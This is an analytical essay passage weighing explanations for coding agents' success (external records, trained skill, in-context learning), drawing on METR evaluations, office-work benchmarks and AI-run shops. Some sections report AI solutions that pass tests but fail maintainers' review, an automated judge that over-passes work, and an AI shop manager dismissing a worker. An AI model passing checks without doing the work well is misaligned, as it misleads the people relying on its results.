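Lopopolo's team saw Codex repeat poor patterns in this way. They spent every Friday cleaning up, until one day a week was no longer enough. They then wrote their principles into the codebase and set background agents to look for violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the approach has worked well so far, but the team doesn't know how coherent a codebase written entirely by agents will remain over several years.

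## What explains the success of coding agents

In their February 2026 conversation, Patel told Amodei he thought AI had advanced so quickly in programming because a codebase gives the model "an external scaffold of memory". He said he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that if a model has everything it needs after reading the codebase into its context window, that reading does the job of on-the-job learning. A new programmer may expect to spend six months understanding a codebase, he said, but "the model just did it in the context".

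Both views can be right about coding agents, because an agent needs a record of the project and the ability to make sense of it within a session. But they lead to different expectations about other jobs. If agents are limited mainly by a lack of good records, they will struggle wherever people keep most of what they know in their heads, even as models improve. If the ability to read and adapt matters more, a capable model can go through old files, ask people questions and do the work, which is how Amodei expects an AI to edit Patel's podcast.

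Amodei also pointed to verifiability, which has little to do with memory. He was nearly certain that AI would master tasks whose results someone can verify, such as coding, and slightly less certain about writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Patel's explanation is external memory. The agent can forget everything between sessions because the project's files keep what it needs.

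Coding agents may also do well because training has already made them excellent programmers by the time a session starts. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code to train on, and software can run a model's program and check the result without a person, so developers can score huge numbers of practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

A third possible explanation, and the closest to Amodei's reply, is that models have a general ability to learn in context. He recalled giving an early model the sizes and prices of some houses and seeing it continue the pattern, roughly as a statistician would, although it had never seen those numbers. He expects reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks to produce more general abilities, just as training on a broad sample of internet text made GPT-2 more versatile than GPT-1.

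| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| External memory | Agents do much worse when a project's records are poor. When the records are good, keeping earlier sessions adds little. |
| Trained skill | Agents also do well in programming contests and when they build programs from nothing. |
| General learning in context | Agents do well with private or invented languages and libraries that they know only from documents. |

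The explanations overlap, since training also improves an agent's ability to search a codebase and to learn from what it finds.

### Success without a project's history

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has useful evidence on trained skill. It designed its tasks to be self-contained and need little background, so a model can't rely on months of recorded decisions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested models on 170 tasks and timed people on most of them. One task, which takes a person about an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Another, which takes about eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

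METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues calculate it by fitting a curve for the chance of success, p:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour ones.

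*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 4 minutes. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. External memory can't explain that rise, because the tasks provided so little. Codebases also had tests, change histories and issue threads long before 2023, so these are unlikely to have caused a sudden improvement.

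Coding agents improved partly by making better use of feedback within a session. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of 31 failed attempts they sampled, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32. An agent that reads an error message and tries something else is learning in context, but it probably acquired the habit in training.

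Contest problems also come without a codebase, and Hübotter and colleagues greatly improved a small model's score on them by training it with feedback. The evidence on building programs from scratch is mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 did well on ProgramBench, where an agent starts without any source code, but the older GPT-5.5 seldom passed every test when it had to keep extending its own programs in SlopCodeBench. The two results aren't directly comparable, but a skilled agent can still struggle as its own program grows.

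### What familiarity is worth to a person

Kwa and colleagues also compared people who knew a codebase with people who didn't. They took five recent issues from one of METR's internal projects and split one of them in two. The project's maintainers resolved the issues as part of their normal work. Skilled contractors who were new to the project then attempted some of the same issues, as did three AI models.

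The maintainers scored the solutions by hand. A score of 1 meant that they could add the solution to the project as it was, 0.75 that it had small flaws but was acceptable, 0.25 that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it needed a fundamental rewrite. The table shows the four issues that have times for both groups. The models' scores are averages over several attempts.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
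|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error in a data-processing step | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Change a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the issue that METR split | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The maintainers needed 35 minutes in all and the contractors 356, about ten times as long. Even then, two of the contractors' four solutions were imperfect. The contractors were working on the same code, so having a good record of the project didn't make an outsider as quick as an insider within an hour or two. Some of the delay came from gaps in general knowledge, such as not knowing what one of the project's tools was for.

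The models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project. None of them wrote the comments successfully in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer could do it in five minutes. Overall, the models succeeded about as often as METR would expect if task length were measured by the contractors' times, and less often than it would expect if task length were measured by the maintainers' times.

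This is evidence against Amodei's reply, at least for 2024 models. If they could learn everything from reading the code that they would from months on the project, they should have found a five-minute job easy. But four timed issues from one project is a very small sample, and current models search code far better. Repeating the comparison with them would test his claim directly.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, and METR tells readers to interpret the results with this difference in mind.

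### Experienced developers working with AI

In February, Patel also brought up a METR trial in which AI had slowed programmers down. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks in projects they knew, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In an update on the trial, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%, according to a table that Willison reproduces.

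The same table shows that AI slowed the developers more on issues they knew better. The contractor comparison helps explain why. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a model's solution, and could fix several of the issues themselves in 5 minutes. Even a perfect solution to one of those issues would save them little time, and a flawed one would slow them down.

Some of the time was lost because the AI didn't retain corrections. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, by a programmer for the web forum LessWrong, describes correcting the same minor faults repeatedly. For example, the AI kept writing "||" where the project's convention was "??", a similar symbol with a slightly different meaning. The programmer could have avoided much of this by saving an instruction, but hadn't got round to it. The codebase presumably contained many examples of the right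 symbol, but the AI didn't reliably follow them.

METR began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

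METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of them held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

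The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. If the improvement is real, better project records probably didn't cause it, because it came within a year. During that time the models improved, and more developers began using agents like Claude Code and Codex, which can search a project for themselves. So the agents may have been making better use of records that already existed.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

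Software can check whether code passes tests, but a maintainer also cares whether the project will be easy to work on next year. METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgments by having four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. According to a summary on daily.dev, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, and they would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Some of the rejected solutions broke other code, and others were poorly written. The maintainers were also inconsistent, accepting only 68% of a set of human-written solutions that the projects had already adopted, and METR adjusted its scores for this.

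In an earlier experiment, METR tested agents on 18 issues from two of the projects in the developer trial and scored their solutions both with the original tests and by hand. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

Trained skill explains this pattern better than external memory does, because developers can most easily train models on work that software can check. Existing code contains many examples of a project's style, so an agent that learned readily from the project's record should also pick up many of the maintainers' standards. However, some of those standards may not be recorded anywhere.

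### Learning from documents alone

To isolate learning in context, researchers could invent a programming language and give an agent only the manual. If the agent programmed as well in that language as in Python, a general ability to learn from documents would be enough to explain its success. If it did much worse, that would mean its success in Python depends more on training.

Some experiments come close to that test. In Continual Learning Bench, Claude Code learned the private conventions of an unfamiliar database, and Arman and Molybog's agent did far better when it had a good description of a source file it couldn't see. Models can therefore learn a lot from documents and feedback within a session, but in both cases they already knew the programming languages they were using.

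The board game Earthborne Rangers provides a better contrast, since models probably saw very little of it in training. In July 2026, models that were already good at programming hardly improved at the game with practice, and even a detailed strategy guide helped them only a little. If they were good at programming mainly because of a general ability to learn from text, the guide should have helped far more. The comparison is imperfect because the game doesn't produce error messages that point to a mistake.

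By the end of the year, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 were improving substantially with practice at the same game. Learning in context may therefore contribute more to future agents than it did to the ones that made coding agents popular.

### The figures of late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate at which it more than triples in six months, about the time a new employee might need to learn a job.

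The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Human times are hard to get for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more. Most human times in the new set are also estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

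Models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models are improving at this too. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

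Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing reported by Infobae in October. Each engineer's daily code contributions in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

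The amount of code a model writes is a poor measure of progress. In February, Amodei called the 90% mark "a very weak criterion". Models were already writing that share of the code at Anthropic, but he guessed that they made the work only 15% to 20% faster overall. Patel pointed out that compilers, which turn a programmer's instructions into a form a computer can run, also write nearly all of the final code. In September, the AI researcher John Schulman told Patel that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times more productive, because people still have to make up for its weaker judgement and its mistakes in checking its own work.

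AI's effect on research has nevertheless become large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

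OpenAI's agents have had uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. That software also has a codebase, so having one doesn't guarantee success.

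In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with what METR's chart would imply for similar models. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the implied horizons from a general index of AI capability. But we would expect a large gap if real tasks depend on unclear goals and background knowledge that METR's tasks leave out.

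None of these figures measures durable learning. METR runs every attempt separately, so horizons could grow from 4 minutes to 27 hours without any model remembering anything between attempts. Long tasks do require learning within a session, but that learning can disappear when the task ends. METR's example of such a task is debugging a complicated system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

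Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. The company released several new models between February and August, so Claude's share of the research could have risen because better models replaced older ones. To show that Claude learns on the job, Anthropic would have to compare the same model's work in its first and sixth months on a project, with and without its notes.

### How much each explanation carries

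Trained skill probably accounts for most of the improvement in coding agents since 2023. Over those years, models got much better at self-contained tasks, where external memory could contribute little. They also became strong programmers before they could learn an unfamiliar game from practice or a written guide. Patel's claim that coding advanced "precisely because" of its external memory is therefore too strong.

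External memory is a better explanation of why agents stay useful on a long project despite forgetting each session. An agent can't know from training that the online shop checks for free delivery before it subtracts a discount, but it can learn this from the shop's code and tests whenever it needs to. This explanation also fits Continual Learning Bench's software job, where access to earlier issues made almost no difference. Most of this memory seems to be in the code itself, since instruction files and change histories had small or inconsistent effects in the experiments that tested them.

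An agent uses that memory by learning in context, so Amodei is right that in-context learning can replace some of what a new programmer learns over months. METR's contractor comparison suggests that it replaced only part of that knowledge for 2024 models, and there is no equally direct measurement for current ones.

If training matters as much as this evidence suggests, better records alone won't make an agent as good at other jobs as it is at programming. Patel could give a model every past episode and every rejected cut, along with his reasons. The model would have a memory more like a codebase, but developers would still have no automatic way to score millions of practice openings.

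## Whether other jobs can be recorded the way software is

For the records of a job outside software to help an agent as much as a codebase does, five things would have to be true:

1. The records show the current state of the work.
2. They give the reasons behind it.
3. Someone, or some software, can check a result quickly and cheaply.
4. Mistakes are reversible.
5. The agent has access to all of this.

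Software often falls short on the second condition, as the price cache shows, but it meets the others very well. Quick checks let an agent correct itself during a session and let developers score practice attempts when they train the next model.

### Taxes, podcasts and consulting

| Condition | A small firm's taxes | Podcast editing | Management consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Bank statements, invoices, last year's return | Recordings, drafts, published episodes | Client data and slides, but much happens in meetings |
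| Reasons | Tax rules are public; the owner's choices may not be on file | Mostly in the host's and editor's heads | Slides argue for the advice but omit office politics |
| Checking | Sums at once, legal judgements perhaps years later | The host within days, the audience within weeks | Spreadsheets at once, the advice itself perhaps never |
| Undoing | Easy before filing, possible afterwards at some cost | Easy before publication | Easy for a draft, hard for a closed factory |
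| Access | Good, if the owner keeps receipts | Good for files, poor for conversations | Limited by confidentiality |

Taxes come closest to software. An agent could run something like a test by preparing last year's return from last year's books and comparing it with the one the accountant filed. Suppose the agent's profit figure is €1,500 lower than the accountant's, because the agent deducted the full €5,000 cost of the owner's van and the accountant deducted only €3,500. The agent can infer that the van was 70% for business. It can't tell whether that is still true now that the owner's daughter borrows the van at weekends, but it can find out by asking one question. A match wouldn't prove that the return was correct, since the accountant may have made a mistake that the tax office hasn't noticed.

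The same test works badly for podcast editing. An agent could cut the raw recording of an old episode, and software could compare the result with the published version. But two good editors would probably choose different openings, so a difference doesn't show that the agent made a mistake, whereas any code that does the job passes a software test. This fits Patel's forecasts. He gave even odds of AI preparing a small firm's taxes by 2028 and of it learning a job like his editor's by 2032.

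Consulting is harder still. Suppose a manufacturer asks which of its five factories to close. Its files contain each factory's costs and orders, but perhaps not the sales director's promise to a large customer that the nearest factory would stay open. The director might mention this to a consultant over lunch but probably wouldn't put it in an email. Once a factory has closed, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed open, so even a complete archive of the consulting firm's past advice would be of little help in judging which advice was good.

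### What an AI editor would find in the archive

In the February conversation, Amodei described an AI editor that would study Patel's old interviews, the public's reactions and the history of edits, and would also question Patel and his staff. Each of these sources reflects a different part of an editor's judgement.

A model would learn the most from the edits. An archive of 200 episodes with 40 cuts each holds 8,000 decisions, enough to show how long an introduction can run and whether false starts stay in. Amodei's examples of an editor's choices were removing a moment when he scratched his head and dropping a long discussion that interested people less. A model could learn to make the first kind of cut from before-and-after clips. For the second kind, the edit history shows the cut but not the reason for it. The discussion may have been dull, the guest may have asked for its removal, or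 the episode may have been too long.

Audience reactions could help settle whether it was dull, but the people who comment online are a small and unusual part of the audience. Viewing figures cover more people and can show the minute they leave. But both describe only the released version, so they can't distinguish a weak opening from an unpopular guest. The host could tell these apart by making two openings and showing each to a random half of the audience, but few small podcasts would bother to do this every week.

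Most of the reasons are in staff messages and people's memories. Amodei's picture is strongest here, because an agent that can ask questions isn't limited to what somebody wrote down. The agent would probably learn the show's style and standing rules by asking. It would do less well at noticing that listeners are getting tired of something, since the staff may not have noticed either.

### Know-how that people cannot state

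Asking people works only if they can answer. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick a familiar face out of thousands without being able to explain how. An editor may similarly hear that a pause is too long without being able to say why, in which case no archive of messages will contain the rule.

Studies of skilled work partly support Polanyi's view. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had contact with people who had already built one.

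Ikujiro Nonaka's *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1991) describes a more hopeful case. Engineers at Matsushita couldn't get a home bread machine to knead dough properly, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer there, trained with a hotel's head baker. Tanaka noticed that the baker stretched the dough in a distinctive way, and the team imitated the effect with ribs inside the machine. A firm can sometimes turn unstated know-how into a design, but this team needed Tanaka's apprenticeship and a year of experiments to do it.

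Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody has had a reason to write it down. The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that firms could write down much of their supposedly tacit knowledge, but don't because the cost exceeds the benefit. AI lowers the cost, because software can transcribe every meeting cheaply, and raises the benefit, because any number of agents can read the transcripts. The sales director's promise is knowledge of this kind, and a recording would preserve it if the director were willing to be recorded making it.

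Consulting firms have tried recording their work on a large scale, with mixed results. In *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance* (2005), Martine Haas and Morten Hansen studied 182 teams at one firm as they bid for work. Highly experienced teams that used the firm's stored documents and colleagues' advice were more likely to lose than inexperienced teams that did so. Stored documents also lowered the chances of teams that particularly needed to stand out from competitors. Clients may not want to pay for advice that resembles somebody else's, a problem programmers usually don't have when they reuse working code.

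The main reply to Polanyi is that a model can learn from enough examples without anyone stating the rule. The economist David Autor discussed this in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), along with the alternative of rearranging the work so that it requires less judgement. Polanyi's own book contains a hint of how to collect the examples. Police had begun to show witnesses pictures of many noses, mouths and other features, from which they could pick out the features of a face they couldn't describe. The police could use these choices even though, as Polanyi noted, the witnesses still couldn't say how they matched the pictures to their memory. A podcast host could likewise choose between two openings without explaining the choice.

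Amodei told Patel that if you give a model a bunch of examples, "it does get it." It's unclear how many it needs. Three such choices per episode, at four episodes a month, produce 144 a year. If the host's taste depended on ten yes-or-no features of an opening, there would be 1,024 combinations, so most would never come up. A model has already learned a lot about stories and doesn't need to see every combination, but it can still draw the wrong lesson. If every opening the host picked were both short and surprising, you couldn't tell from the choices which quality mattered. A good agent would then write an opening that is long and surprising, and ask the host again. The host's taste may also change over the year.

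### Paid projects and office work in 2026

Several tests now measure how well AI does other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, product designs and animated advertisements. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

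Not knowing the workplace explains very little of the remaining 84%, because each project comes with a brief and the necessary files. The failures mostly involve craft and the use of professional software. When asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a much better model than its predecessors did, but gave the stone crude, rounded prongs. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a rough, untextured shape.

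Checking such work is expensive too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models' work, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Training a model on that judge's scores would reward a lot of work that clients would reject.

Agents do much better at ordinary office documents. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten the professional on 74% of tasks by February. These tasks also supply what the model needs or let it search the web, so its failures again have other causes, such as formatting, which was often the problem when GPT-5 lost to the professionals.

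High scores on these tests don't show that an agent could do the job. Brand and Burnham point out that the model gets one set of instructions, with no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback, and that the tasks are isolated from a company's wider policies and strategy. OpenAI has acknowledged similar limits, saying that a job usually involves more than "tasks that can be written down" (quoted in CoinGeek) and that real tasks are rarely "clearly defined with a prompt and reference files" (quoted in Futurism).

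The best test of whether records are enough is AA-Briefcase, which simulates four projects lasting several weeks in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Specialists from companies including McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group helped write it. The agent gets an archive like a real office's, with more than 3,500 emails, 25,000 Slack messages, and documents that sometimes contradict one another. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that in June Claude Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

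That figure sounds worse than it is, because one slip fails the whole task. An agent that met each of 20 requirements 90% of the time would meet all 20 only 12% of the time. Pass rates by the number of files an agent had to read are more informative. The better models passed about 55% of checks that needed only the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Having to find and combine records therefore lowered their pass rate by up to 15 percentage points, but they had already failed about 45% of the checks that needed no records. The necessary information was available to them in both cases. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models often overlooked relevant files, while stronger ones more often missed some of the requirements, either in the task itself or buried in the files.

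Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5. In early December, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so the best current models would presumably meet every requirement more often. But agents still start each task without their own work from earlier weeks, whereas an employee in the sixth week of a project would have that work and remember what the client disliked about it.

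### Shops run by AI

Running a shop for months is closer to holding a job. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff. It lost money at first, partly because it sold things for less than they cost. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, software for tracking customers, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid. They also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. After these changes, it rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic compares the procedures to "institutional memory", which suggests that Claudius struggled early on partly because it lacked information that a better record could supply. The newer models must have helped too.

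Keeping records didn't fix all of the shop's problems. Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. The chief executive agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice. Stricter instructions reduced that tendency, but more notes about the shop wouldn't change it.

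In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). It soon got staff schedules wrong and placed large, unnecessary orders.

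Luna's best-known decision shows an agent failing to use its own records. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and someone had to remind it. A policy is about the easiest thing in a workplace to write down, and having this one on record was not enough. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, and that agents have trouble acting without a direct prompt. This is a separate weakness, because a shop manager has to notice repeated lateness without being prompted.

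Neither Luna's shop nor a similar café in Stockholm has been a commercial success. A visitor in September found the shop losing money, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running Mona, its AI manager, often costs at least as much as the café takes in that day. It is hard to say how much of this is the agents' fault, because many shops and cafés with human managers also lose money in their first year, and there was no matching human-run business to compare either one with.

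### Training each skill in advance

If a job's records are poor, developers can try to train the skill before the model is deployed. AI companies pay specialist firms to build environments where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this spending is hard to reconcile with predictions of AGI within a few years. In his view, AGI is not close unless models will soon learn on the job, and models that can do so won't need to be taught Excel in advance, just as people don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

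One reply is that a company pays for training once and every customer benefits. If an environment that costs $500,000 to build teaches a skill that 50,000 firms need, the cost is $10 per firm, much less than having each firm's agent learn the skill separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

His example comes from a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute that, but he objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own, so building a training process for every one would cost more than it saved. Nobody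 builds one when it would cost $500,000 for a single laboratory's slides. A human assistant learns such a task from a few comments and moves on to the next.

The reply about shared costs weakens Patel's dilemma but doesn't answer this objection. Even a model that could learn on the job would be more useful if it already knew Excel, for the same reason that people who can learn at work still go to school. The companies' spending is therefore weak evidence of when they expect on-the-job learning to arrive. But advance training is worth the money only for skills that many customers need, such as applying tax rules, making slides or removing background noise from a recording, and not for details like a client's office politics or a host's taste.

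A comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that agents could eventually take over the training process. They would notice which skills their customers needed, build the practice environments and train the next version of the model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it, and together they might learn a new job faster than people do. The commenter admits that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. It also wouldn't work directly for a podcast host, because each host's job is unique.

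Amodei hopes that varied practice will teach something more general than the skills practised. For editing, that might mean training a model on thousands of hosts until it became good at working out a new host's taste from a few cuts. Those thousands of hosts would first have to watch and score cuts for the training.
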